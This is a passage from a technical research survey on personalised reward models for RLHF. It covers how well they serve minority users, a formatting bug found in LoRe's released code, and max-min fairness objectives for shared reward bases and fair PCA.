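The same difficulty affects evidence from real annotators. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict individual annotators' labels. The models' normalised squared error rose by over 0.02 on average for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with the others. The amount of data per annotator was a much weaker predictor of error. Models that neglect rare opinions would produce this pattern, but so would careless annotators, who disagree more with others and are harder for any model to predict.

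Filters meant to remove careless annotators can miss them and remove people with minority opinions instead. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods for detecting spam on crowdsourcing sites, many of which look for unusual labelling, and found that most spammers had answer distributions much like those of good annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate minority opinions from careless answers. It keeps disagreement that is systematic within a background group and discounts the rest. In tests on synthetic data, this recovered the true labels better than traditional methods of combining annotations. But it relies on preferences following background, so it may not work for a user whose preferences differ from those of their background group.

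Repeated questions require no such assumption. An annotator who clicks at random has a 3% chance of matching all of five earlier answers, so a few repeats are enough to rule out random clicking for someone with firm preferences. Someone with the 68% agreement found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would need about thirty repeats for reasonable confidence. The second showing should reverse the order of the responses, since someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design, with a long delay, for ratings of how similar two responses are. It also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, and annotators rated these as maximally similar 46 out of 48 times.

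## Do personalised reward models predict minority users worse?

Researchers can simulate users who always pick the response with the higher reward. If a model predicts such a user badly, inconsistent answers can't be the reason.

Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models on simulated users, all built on the same language model with four billion parameters. One was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same reward for everyone. The other three were personalised:

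- VPL (variational preference learning) has one network that compresses a user's earlier picks into a vector and another that computes rewards from that vector and the response.
- GPO (group preference optimisation) gives a transformer some of a user's earlier picks and trains it, over many users, to predict other picks by the same user.
- P-RLHF (personalised RLHF) learns a vector for each user and places it in front of the text that the language model reads.

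On PersonalLLM, the minority is again the 15 of 100 users with the lowest support rates. Each user had 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. Of the 500 users in DSP, 60% like one response style, 25% like another, and 5% like each of the remaining three. The minority is everyone who likes one of those three.

| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
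| One reward for all | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |

All four models predicted minority users' preferences less accurately than majority users'. VPL and GPO did little or nothing to help minority users, and on PersonalLLM both did worse than the single reward. P-RLHF cut the accuracy gap between the groups from 31 points to 19 on PersonalLLM and from 47 to 9 on DSP. Its average accuracy on DSP was 5.4 points above the single reward's. That gain came entirely from minority users, since majority accuracy fell slightly.

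Another result from the same experiments suggests that the remaining gap doesn't arise simply because minority preferences are harder to learn. When Zhao and colleagues trained P-RLHF further on the minority's picks alone, minority accuracy rose to 86.7% on PersonalLLM and 82.7% on DSP, though majority accuracy fell. The network can therefore learn most of what minority users want from the picks they supplied, but it doesn't do so when trained on everyone's picks together.

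The PersonalLLM figures rest on very few distinct preferences. As in LoRe's "very diverse" setting, each user's preferences almost exactly match one of ten reward models, so each model should have about ten matching users. The 15 users with the lowest support are then mostly those who match the one or two models that disagree most with the rest. Their preferences are about as common as those of any other model, but the other models agree more with one another. The 300 test pairs for these users give a standard error of about three points, but this doesn't account for the choice of reward models, and different outlying models might give quite different results.

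### How a model can do worse than guessing

The model predicts 31.5% of the minority's picks correctly, while random guessing would get half of them right. The way the DSP pairs are built explains most of this gap.

Each DSP user's pairs set a response in their favourite style against one in another style, chosen at random from the remaining four. Let p_s be the share of users who like style s. Pairs of styles s and t come only from users who like one of the two, so over all users

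P(s preferred to t) = p_s / (p_s + p_t)

A Bradley–Terry model can match these probabilities exactly by giving each style the reward log p_s. The best single reward for DSP therefore ranks the styles by popularity, with the style with 60% of users first, the one with 25% second, and the other three tied.

For a minority user, half of the pairs contain one of the two popular styles, and the popularity score gets all of these wrong. The other half contain another minority style, and the score gets half of these right by chance, so the user's expected accuracy is 25%. Expected accuracy is 100% for the larger of the two majority groups and 75% for the other, or about 93% for the two combined.

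The model must also recognise the styles from the text. If it does so in 70% of pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy becomes 32.5% for the minority and 79.9% for the majority. Both are close to the 31.5% and 78.8% that the single reward achieved.

By the same arithmetic, P-RLHF could have reached its 69.7% for the minority without learning to tell a liking for literary answers from a liking for entertaining ones. A model that learns only that a user disagrees with the majority, and reverses the popularity score for that user, gets every pair with a popular style right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. The 82.7% after extra training on the minority requires some knowledge of the separate styles. A shared reward basis with a single function could make the same reversal if it allowed negative weights.

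One test case shows the error. A user who liked literary answers asked for three things a person needs for a job hunt. The two answers to choose between were a rhymed one and a sober list in the voice of an experienced researcher. P-RLHF gave the rhymed answer a reward 3.8 lower than the list's, which means it predicted a 2% chance that this user would pick the rhymed answer.

PersonalLLM can also produce scores below 50%. Each of its pairs compares a user's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. If a user often disagrees with everyone else, a model fitted to everyone else will often rank the least favourite higher. This probably explains why GPO scored 34% for the minority and 89% for the majority.

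### Neglecting a minority or failing to personalise

A personalised model can predict minority users' preferences poorly because it learns common preferences better than rare ones, or because it has hardly learned to tell users apart. In the second case, it gives everyone roughly the same reward, which suits minority users least. VPL and GPO appear to do this on DSP, where they score within about two points of the single reward for both groups.

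An earlier comparison supports this for VPL. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several personalised models on eight PersonalLLM users, each of whom always chose according to a single reward model. They define a minority user as one for whom the majority vote of all users matches fewer than half of that user's choices. Only user 8 met this definition, with the majority vote matching 33% of their choices.

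| Model | User 8 | Mean of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | 35% | 77% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% |
| A separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |

VPL's accuracy matched the single reward's to two decimal places for each of the eight users, so it had apparently learned nothing about individuals. GPO did very well for user 8 but scored only 46% and 49% for two users who were not in the minority. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, it scored 34% for the PersonalLLM minority. The two experiments differ in the number of users, the amount of data and the underlying language model, so the reversal has no obvious single cause. A bad result for one minority under GPO is therefore weak evidence about how it will do for another.

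Comparing P-RLHF with separate models is more useful, because it shows what each user gains or loses by sharing a model. Six users gained between 3 and 15 points from sharing, one lost 3 points, and user 8 lost 14. P-RLHF also did worse for user 8 than simply reversing the common reward, which would have scored 65%. A shared basis fitted to common preferences should produce this pattern, but user 8 is a single case and the reported accuracies have no error bars.

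A user with unusual preferences could still do well. User 7 was the second worst served by the single reward, at 58%, but gained the most from sharing, reaching 88%. The users' picks don't show why. Perhaps user 7 differed from most users in ways that some others shared, while user 8 mostly wanted the opposite of what the others wanted.

Dong and colleagues also used P-SOUPS, a dataset with no minority. Its simulated users want opposite things in expertise, informativeness and style, in equal numbers, and a majority vote matches between 51% and 59% of each user's picks. With the most training data, the single reward scored 49%, GPO 51%, VPL 62% and P-RLHF 86%. GPO and VPL therefore have trouble with opposed preferences even when the opposing groups are equal in size, so their poor scores on DSP are weak evidence that unbalanced data causes personalised models to neglect minorities. P-RLHF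 provides better evidence, because it clearly learns to tell users apart and still leaves a gap between majority and minority users.

### What may carry over to a shared basis

Each of these personalised models computes a reward r(x, y, z_u), where z_u represents the user. This reward isn't a weighted sum of K fixed functions, so none of the models is a shared reward basis. In P-RLHF, for example, the user's vector can change how the language model processes the whole response. The rewards such a model can produce don't form a linear span, so the approximation error of a linear basis has no exact counterpart here.

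Like LoRe and PReF, P-RLHF trains a single set of shared parameters to reduce the total loss over everyone's picks. The gap that remains under P-RLHF suggests that this kind of training can fit a minority poorly even when the model is flexible enough to fit it well. A linear basis trained this way is also pulled towards common preferences and has less capacity to fit others, so it seems reasonable to expect a gap there too. P-RLHF's results don't show how large that gap would be, because its size depends on the rank, the rules on weights and the embeddings.

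A modest linear basis can also represent every user in these datasets. Ten functions are enough for PersonalLLM, as explained above, and two are enough for DSP. To see why two are enough, the five styles can be placed at the corners of a regular pentagon centred on the origin, with the coordinates of the corners as the two basis functions. A user whose weights point towards the corner of their favourite style then gives that style the highest reward. Five points along a quarter circle work in the same way with non-negative weights that sum to one, so LoRe could represent these users too. If a linear basis with two or more functions predicted DSP's minority badly, the cause would therefore be the fit or the embeddings rather than the rank.

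Most published results for linear bases are averages, so we can't tell from them whether the models predict minority users worse. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM users drawn the same way as Zhao and colleagues' users, and report an average accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 86.4% for a single reward. LoRe could average 93.8% by predicting 85% of users perfectly and a 15% minority with only 59% accuracy. *One Adapts to Any*, which uses two basis functions on PRISM and Reddit TLDR, also reports accuracy averaged over users.

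### What happens with real annotators

The data from real annotators in the study by Dong and colleagues don't show whether personalised reward models predict minority users worse, because none of the annotators was a minority user. They were the five workers who had labelled the most pairs of summaries in the Reddit TLDR data, and a majority vote matched between 81% and 87% of each worker's picks. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, since each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people all judged the same pairs by tossing coins, the majority vote would still match 69% of each person's picks.

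Personalisation brought a small gain for these workers. With 35,000 training comparisons, P-RLHF scored 68% and the single reward scored 64%. Separate models for each worker scored only 62%, even though the workers had supplied far more data than most users will.

Eldagla and colleagues ran the more direct test, because their model is a shared linear basis with signed weights. After fitting it, they set every user's deviation from the population term to zero, which did not reduce accuracy on the 200 Community Alignment participants. The full model's accuracy minus that of the shared part alone was −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, averaged over several ranks and five random starts.

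Replacing each user's fitted reward direction with one fitted to a random other user made almost no difference to scores on that user's held-out pairs in PRISM or Community Alignment. For simulated users, the same swap lowered scores by 40 points.

If this is typical, a personalised model applies only the population's reward to a minority user. The single-reward rows in the tables above would then apply to that user, not the P-RLHF rows.

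The null result is an average, so a minority of users could still benefit from personal weights. Suppose that 5% of users gain ten points from their personal weights, while the other 95% lose 0.6 points each because the weights fit noise in their picks. The average change is then −0.07 points, which is what Eldagla and colleagues found. Even without such losses, a ten-point gain for two users out of 200 would raise the average by only 0.1 points, which is well within the spread between runs.

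The version with one basis function gives slight evidence about users who want the opposite of most people. With one function, the personal weight can change a user's predicted ranking only by reversing it, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases (200 users in five runs). Average accuracy fell by 0.07 points. Only the reversals could have caused this, so the affected users lost roughly five points each, assuming they had a typical number of test pairs. A reversal would have raised accuracy for someone who really wanted the opposite. However, the spread between runs is as large as the effect, and the penalty on deviations makes reversals rare.

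### How strong was the planted preference?

A null result could mean that the method can't detect preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues planted one in PRISM's embeddings, as described earlier. With fifteen picks per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Directions fitted to individual users reached 88%, while a single direction shared by all users stayed at 57%. The results were almost the same for a random direction and for directions that represented confidence or fluency.

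This rules out a gross fault in the code and shows that fifteen picks can be enough, but the planted preference was very easy to detect. In each pair of responses, the researchers replaced the difference along the chosen direction with a new one that was half as long as the typical full difference between two responses. An embedding has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical difference along a random direction is only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the full length. The planted difference was therefore about 32 times as large as the one it replaced, and it made up about a fifth of the squared length of the new full difference.

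The only other non-zero strength that Eldagla and colleagues report is eight times stronger. The method must start to miss the preference at some strength between zero and one half, but nobody knows where. Real preferences about, say, worked examples probably fall in that range. The two groups in the test also wanted exactly opposite things, so every user's picks helped to reveal the same direction. If only 1% of users held a preference, the other users' picks wouldn't help to reveal it in this way. Eldagla and colleagues say that their controls don't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

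### LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM

The null result seems to contradict the LoRe paper. Bose and colleagues report these accuracies on PRISM, with fewer than four training comparisons per user:

| Model | Users in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One reward for all | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

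PAL, another personalised model, describes each user as a blend of prototype users. If LoRe's figures are right, personal weights add 7 to 10 points on the same data where Eldagla and colleagues found no gain.

Eldagla and colleagues found two faults when they ran the LoRe team's released code. The first affects the optional penalty that is meant to pull the basis towards the pretrained reward. The code loaded the pretrained model without its scoring layer and took a column from an unrelated internal layer instead, so the penalty pulled the basis towards a meaningless direction.

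The second fault affects the accuracies much more. The preprocessing stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list. When the code converted these into network input, the rejected response had brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A reward function could score almost every pair correctly, in both the training and test data, by penalising the brackets, and all the basis functions converged on this feature.

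When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and discarded 151 turns with no rejected response, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. They don't name the dataset for this result, but they also report 59% for the pretrained reward model on PRISM, so LoRe did no better than a model that hadn't been fitted to these users.

The fault would also invalidate any check on fairness. Rejected responses have brackets whatever the user's preferences, so a model that detects brackets predicts minority users' choices as well as everyone else's. An audit of accuracy by user would show nearly perfect accuracy and almost no inequality.

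It's less clear that the fault explains the published 71%. A model that can exploit the brackets should score about 98%, as the released code did. The single reward in the LoRe paper should also have benefited, because one function is enough to detect brackets, yet it scored only 62.5% overall. The published runs may have used a different version of the preprocessing that weakened the fault's effect. According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose and colleagues privately attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing, but that explanation doesn't reconcile the two figures. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. Until they or others reproduce the 71% with clean data, it is poor evidence that personal weights help real users.

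The fault may or may not have affected the LoRe paper's other datasets. On Reddit TLDR, the paper reports a smaller gain over the single reward, from 63.7% to 66.5% with 150 comparisons per training user. Dong and colleagues found a similar gain of four points on the same source of data, using different code and a different model. This agreement gives some reason to think that summarisation workers have individual preferences that a model can learn, but one study had only five workers and the other only forty.

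### Do people have stable preferences to find?

The simplest explanation of the null result is that annotators have similar stable preferences. They may disagree often, but mostly because each annotator is inconsistent.

We can roughly estimate how much personal weights could improve accuracy. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people gave the same answer twice 68% of the time, which puts the best possible accuracy between 68% and 80%. The population direction predicted between 67% and 70.5% of the Community Alignment picks, depending on the sample and the split. If annotators there were equally consistent, personal weights could add anything from nothing to about 13 points. Dong and colleagues also define the possible gain from personalisation as the gap between a single reward's accuracy and the users' consistency. They put a question mark for their real annotators'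 consistency because nobody had asked them the same question twice.

Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two random halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's picks, and the other half's own direction predicted 67.2%. This similarity doesn't show that participants agree, because random halves contain about the same mix of people. If 5% of participants wanted something different, about 5% of each half would want it, and the two directions would still predict equally well.

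There is also evidence of real differences. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found that people were divided over values in all five countries, and at least some of that division probably reflects lasting opinions.

Learned personal reward models can also fail where better ones would help. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to choose among candidate texts for individual users. In a task based on product reviews, models trained on each user's own data did worse than a single model trained on the whole population. Both fell far short of an oracle, an idealised reward model that marks the upper limit, so the personal models' failure can't mean that there was nothing personal to learn.

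### Is there too little data?

PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person as the Community Alignment sample, so a null result on PRISM is not surprising. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that the personal terms did not help the participants with the most data, either the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

That check is weaker than it looks. Fitting K weights freely to n picks costs about K/(2n) in extra loss per pick, by a standard large-sample approximation. Leaving out a personal preference costs about 0.1·s² per pick, where s is its strength relative to the shared preference, if the reward differences from the shared preference have a standard deviation of 1. Fitting the personal preference pays off only when the second cost is larger:

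s² > K/(0.2·n)

The median participant had 225 pairs, and about 135 of them were used for training. With eight functions, a personal preference must then be more than about 54% as strong as the shared one for the test to detect it. The threshold is about 52% for someone with 250 pairs, so looking only at the people with the most data barely changes which preferences the test can detect. With fifteen picks, the personal preference would have to be about 1.6 times as strong as the shared one, although the approximation is crude for so few picks.

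A well-chosen penalty on the weights lowers these thresholds because it reduces the noise. Correlation between pairs, such as those from the same turn of a conversation, raises them. The thresholds also assume that the basis already contains the right directions. Eight basis functions have 32,768 parameters to fit, and the 200 participants supplied about 27,000 training pairs. A weak preference that few people share would be hard to find in so little data, however many choices each of those people had made.

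The method worked well for Eldagla and colleagues' simulated users, who each judged about as many pairs as the real users. But the simulated users made no mistakes and judged only pairs on which they had a clear preference, so the same number of choices from real users contains much less information.

### Do the embeddings carry the preference?

The frozen network, trained on everyone's pooled choices, may discard the features that people's preferences depend on, even if those preferences are stable and people give enough picks.

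The planted preference can't be used to test this, because Eldagla and colleagues added it directly to the embeddings. If a real user prefers worked examples, the embedding's 4,096 numbers must first capture whether the text contains them. Their simulated users have the same limitation.

The natural test is to train the whole network on choices labelled by user, and results from Dong and colleagues suggest that this may help. Their version of P-RLHF, which fine-tunes the language model, gained four points on real annotators. GPO, which uses fixed embeddings from the same language model, scored five points below the single reward on the same annotators. On P-SOUPS, where users have opposed preferences, GPO scored 51% and P-RLHF scored 86%.

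GPO also differs from P-RLHF in its architecture and training, so the embeddings may not be the cause. The five real annotators had each supplied thousands of picks, so the amount of data could explain their four-point gain just as well. Of the three explanations, a shortage of data has the most support on PRISM. On Community Alignment, the results so far are compatible with all three, alone or together.

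## What happens when the basis is trained for the worst-off user?

Ordinary training minimises the total loss, so it sacrifices a few users' preferences whenever that improves the fit for enough others. A developer who wants to avoid this can change the objective. A max-min objective for a shared basis looks for the functions φ that make the largest loss of any user as small as possible, when each user has their best permitted weights:

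min over φ of [ max over users u of ( min over permitted w of L_u(w · φ) ) ]

The innermost step fits each user's weights. The middle step finds the user whose loss is still the highest, and the outer step adjusts the functions to lower that loss. Ordinary training has a sum over users where this formula has a maximum. (The name comes from stating the same goal in terms of benefits, where the developer maximises the minimum.)

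### What it costs in the running example

In the example with 45, 45 and 10 users, the shares of reward that the three kinds of user lose under a two-function basis always sum to 1. The largest share is therefore at least one third, so the max-min basis is the equal split described earlier, in which every user loses a third and scores about 80%. The average score drops from 95% to 80%, because ninety users each drop 20 points while the other ten each gain 30.

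Group sizes don't affect this result. It would be the same if 98 users liked brevity, one liked formality and one liked worked examples.

One basis that achieves the equal split leaves out the direction in which all three features rise together. For a user who likes brevity and has no opinion about formality or worked examples, its best reward is 2/3 times brevity, minus 1/3 times formality, minus 1/3 times worked examples. The system would therefore mark down formal answers and worked examples for this user.

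Under this objective, everyone loses more reward with each additional unrelated taste. With m unrelated tastes and K functions, each user loses a share (m − K)/m of their reward. If seven idiosyncratic users join the hundred, there are ten tastes, so everyone loses 80% and scores about 65%. Users lose less when their tastes overlap. If the ten minority users want 0.6 times brevity plus 0.8 times worked examples, everyone loses only a sixth of their reward under the max-min basis and scores about 87%.

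Adding a third function removes the conflict, and the improvement is clearer in the highest loss than in the average. Under ordinary training, going from two functions to three lowers the average squared error from 10% to 0 and the highest from 100% to 0. A developer who plotted the highest loss against the rank would probably not stop at two functions, provided there were enough picks to measure that loss.

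### One language model for the worst-off group

The best-known max-min method in this field addresses a different conflict. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward for each group of users and then train a single language model π for all of them:

maximise over π: min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r_g is the reward of group g, E is the average over prompts and the model's responses, and the last term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point π_ref. The objective follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from the economist Amartya Sen. Under this rule, society should maximise the utility of its worst-off individual.

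The method groups users itself. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits each reward model to its assigned users, and repeats until the assignments stabilize. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and taking a reinforcement-learning step to increase that group's reward.

Suppose half the users want short answers and half want long ones. A single language model that gives everyone the same responses has to compromise, perhaps with answers of medium length, even if both rewards are known exactly. A shared basis with signed weights can give each half its own ranking using one function for length. If users conflict over which functions the basis should contain, adding more functions can remove that conflict.

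Picking the worst-off group by its expected reward also requires a common zero for the rewards, such as each group's average reward under the starting model. Without one, adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would change no predictions but would make that group look 10 points better off, and the training might ignore it. A max-min basis avoids this problem because it compares groups by prediction loss.

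In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive texts and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long texts, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

The main experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and three datasets. In each dataset, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences. After four iterations, the method had assigned every user to the correct group. GPT-4 then took each group's point of view and judged how often each trained model's answers beat the untrained model's on 50 prompts. The ratios give the numbers of users from groups A and B in the data used to train the single reward.

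| Training | P1: A | P1: B | P2: A | P2: B | P3: A | P3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Group B does about 12 points better under max-min than under the single reward trained on 10:1 data, and group A loses nothing. But the max-min model appears to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, group B gains about 4 points on average and group A about 1. These gains are consistent in direction, but with 50 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so they are too small to establish much.

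### Raising the weight of groups with high losses

A second method comes closer to a max-min basis, because it lets different groups have different responses. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a language model directly on picks, without a separate reward model, and add the group's name to each prompt. The groups then compete for the model's capacity, much as users compete for a place in a basis. The training minimises the loss of the worst-off group, which is the same as

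min over π of [ max over α of Σ_g α_g · L_g(π) ]

where the group weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

In practice, the weights shift gradually. At each step, the algorithm draws a pick at random, which comes from some group g, and updates that group's weight:

α_g ← α_g · exp( η · (N/N_g) · loss on this pick )

The method then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the language model, multiplying the usual update by α_g · N/N_g, where α_g is group g's weight, N is the total number of picks and N_g is the number from group g. The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups coming up less often. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.69 and 0.20 per pick, then with a step size of η = 0.1 the first group has about 73% of the weight after 20 steps. Once its loss falls below the other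 group's, its share begins to shrink.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this with a two-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred response was the most popular answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. It gave most weight to the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, these were Egypt and Japan, which supplied more data than India or China. The method therefore gives more weight to groups that are harder to fit, whether or not they are small. The experiment is also weak evidence about minority users, because using each country's most popular answer as the preferred response leaves out everyone there who disagrees.

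A developer could apply the same weight update to the users of a shared basis, but in the running example it would not find the max-min basis. If the three kinds of user have total weights a₁, a₂ and a₃, the weighted squared error is

a₁n₁² + a₂n₂² + a₃n₃²

The weighted loss is lowest when the basis drops whichever kind of user has the smallest weight. If the developer refits the basis after each weight update, it fits two kinds perfectly and drops the third, whose weight then rises until the basis drops another kind instead. The logistic loss makes this worse because, with equal total weights, dropping one kind gives an average loss of 0.23 per pick, while the equal split gives about 0.41. To avoid this, the developer would have to reduce the highest loss directly, in small steps, without refitting in between.

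Ramesh and colleagues prove that their procedure converges when the loss is convex, as it is when training only the last layer of a language model. The loss of a shared basis isn't convex, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown functions, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Later uses of these ideas

Most related work applies fairness after the rewards have been learned. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study what is in effect a shared basis fitted to everyone's pooled choices, so the basis still favours common preferences. They use social choice only when combining the learned rewards to train one model for everybody.

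*APPA* (2026) compares ways of combining rewards from several groups during training. According to the paper, using only the lowest group's reward discards the information from all other groups at each step, and learning may stall once the worst-off group has improved. Its method gives every group some weight, and more to groups with a history of low rewards. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the method returns to a plain average.

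Zhao and colleagues train personalised reward models for fairness, but they aim to help the minority without loss to the majority, which differs from the max-min goal. No one appears to have tested the max-min objective on preference data for a linear reward basis with separate weights for each user.

### Fair principal component analysis

The closest theory that researchers have worked out in detail concerns principal component analysis. Samadi and colleagues look for a d-dimensional subspace that minimises the largest excess error of any group:

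min over subspaces V of [ max over groups g of (1/n_g) · ( error_g(V) − error_g(V_g) ) ]

Here n_g is the number of data points in group g and V_g is the best d-dimensional subspace for that group alone. With two groups, both provably have the same excess error at the optimum. With more groups, the excess errors may differ.

Ordinary principal component analysis has a quick exact solution, but the fair version is harder. The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which it can include a fraction of a direction, as long as the fractions add up to d. In the running example, it could include two thirds of each of the three features, which serves all users equally but uses three dimensions instead of two. A second step then reduces the number of dimensions, but not always all the way to d.

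For two groups, the algorithm of Samadi and colleagues needs at most one extra dimension, and for k groups at most k − 1. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, lower this to

⌊ √(2k + 1/4) − 3/2 ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Groups | Extra dimensions, Samadi and colleagues | Extra dimensions, Tantipongpipat and colleagues |
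|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 99 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 43 |

With these extra dimensions, no group's excess error is higher than the lowest maximum achievable with d dimensions. The numbers of extra dimensions are upper limits, and a particular problem may need fewer. In the running example, two functions are enough to achieve the equal split, although the formula allows for a third.

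A developer can therefore get a max-min subspace for a handful of groups with almost no increase in rank. The guarantee is much weaker if every user counts as a group. For a thousand users, it allows 43 extra functions, which is more than most published bases have in total. Tantipongpipat and colleagues also prove that finding the exact solution is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow, even with a single dimension, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case exactly. All these results assume squared error, fully known data and unrestricted weights, so they apply to reward bases only approximately.

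In experiments with photographs of faces, principal component analysis reproduced women's faces less accurately than men's, even when the researchers sampled both equally often. Women's excess error was about five to ten times men's. The fair version of the analysis brought both groups' excess error to a common level in between, so men's faces lost some accuracy.

Max-min is one of several ways to balance users. Tantipongpipat and colleagues also consider maximising the product of the groups' benefits, known as Nash social welfare. The table shows the results of applying three objectives to the hundred users, where each user's benefit is the share of reward that the basis captures.

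| Objective | Majority loses | Minority loses | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total error | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Highest product over users | 10% | 80% | 90% | 65% | 87% |
| Lowest maximum error | 33% | 33% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The product objective never leaves a user with nothing, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. Unlike max-min, it also depends on how many people share a taste.

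### Does the protection extend to new users?

Training can lower the highest loss only among users who supplied picks. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Worst-case low-rank approximations* that lowering this loss also protects some later populations. They describe each training group by its covariance matrix, which records how much the group's data vary in each direction. If a new group's covariance is a weighted average of the training groups' covariances, its loss can't exceed that of the worst-off training group. The guarantee therefore covers a later population that contains the same kinds of users in any proportions.

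The guarantee does not cover a person who combines known tastes in a new way. Suppose a newcomer to the running example likes brevity, formality and worked examples equally. The max-min basis described above leaves out this combination, so it would lose the newcomer's entire reward. The basis from ordinary training would lose only a third of it. Other bases with the same equal split leave out a different combination, such as brevity plus formality minus worked examples, and would lose only 11% of the newcomer's reward. These bases and the one described above score equally on the max-min objective. People who like several things at once are probably common, so a developer should test a max-min basis on users who were not included in training.

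Fries and colleagues extend their method to tables with missing entries, such as film ratings, in which several groups share one set of item scores and each viewer has their own weights. This is probably the nearest published counterpart to a max-min reward basis. Using climate measurements, they trained the method on some regions of the world and tested it on others, repeating this for 20 ways of dividing the regions. Compared with ordinary principal component analysis, the method raised the lowest share of variance explained in any region by a median of 26% in training regions and 17% in new ones. The average share explained across training regions fell by a median of 7.5%. That is a much smaller drop than in the running example, perhaps because the regions' data overlap.

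### Does max-min chase the noisiest annotator?

The user with the highest loss can easily be someone whom no basis could help. An annotator who clicks at random has an expected loss of at least log 2, or 0.69 per new pick, under any reward function. If one such person joins the hundred users, the highest loss is 0.69 whether or not the basis leaves out the minority, so the max-min objective no longer favours the equal split.

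Milder noise can also make a max-min objective on raw losses prioritize the wrong user. A user who picks the better response 73% of the time has a loss of at least 0.58, even with a perfect reward. A fully consistent user who loses a third of their reward has a loss of about 0.41. The objective would prioritize the first user, who has nothing to gain, over the second.

The remedy is to minimise the largest excess loss, which is a user's loss minus the loss of that user's own best model. The random clicker and the 73% user then both score zero, and the consistent user scores 0.41. Fries and colleagues show that this works exactly for squared error in principal component analysis. Independent noise of variance σ² in every direction adds K·σ² to the variance that any K functions explain, including the group's own best K, so it cancels in the difference.

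With real picks, a developer has to estimate the best possible loss, and a careless estimate makes the problem worse. A private model with 4,096 adjustable numbers can memorise 200 random clicks and reach a loss close to zero on them. The random clicker's excess loss then appears to be 0.69, as high as that of a user whose preferences the basis misses completely. The developer therefore needs to measure both losses on held-out picks, or estimate each user's consistency from repeated questions. Even then, the highest of many noisy estimates mostly reflects bad luck, like the lowest accuracy score discussed earlier.

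A minimum group size reduces this problem, because a few careless members can't dominate a large group's average. Without a minimum, the factor N/N_g in the method of Ramesh and colleagues can become very large. If a group supplies 10 picks out of 10,000, the method multiplies each one by 1,000, including any mistakes. However, users whose preferences few others share can't form a group large enough to meet the minimum.

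### Does it level down?

Critics of equality often object that it can make some people worse off without helping anyone. A max-min objective can allow this when the worst-off user's loss can't fall any further, because lowering the other users' losses then doesn't improve the objective. The most common cause is a user whose picks are hard to predict, and using excess loss removes it. A developer can also break ties by choosing the basis with the lowest total loss among all those with the same highest loss.

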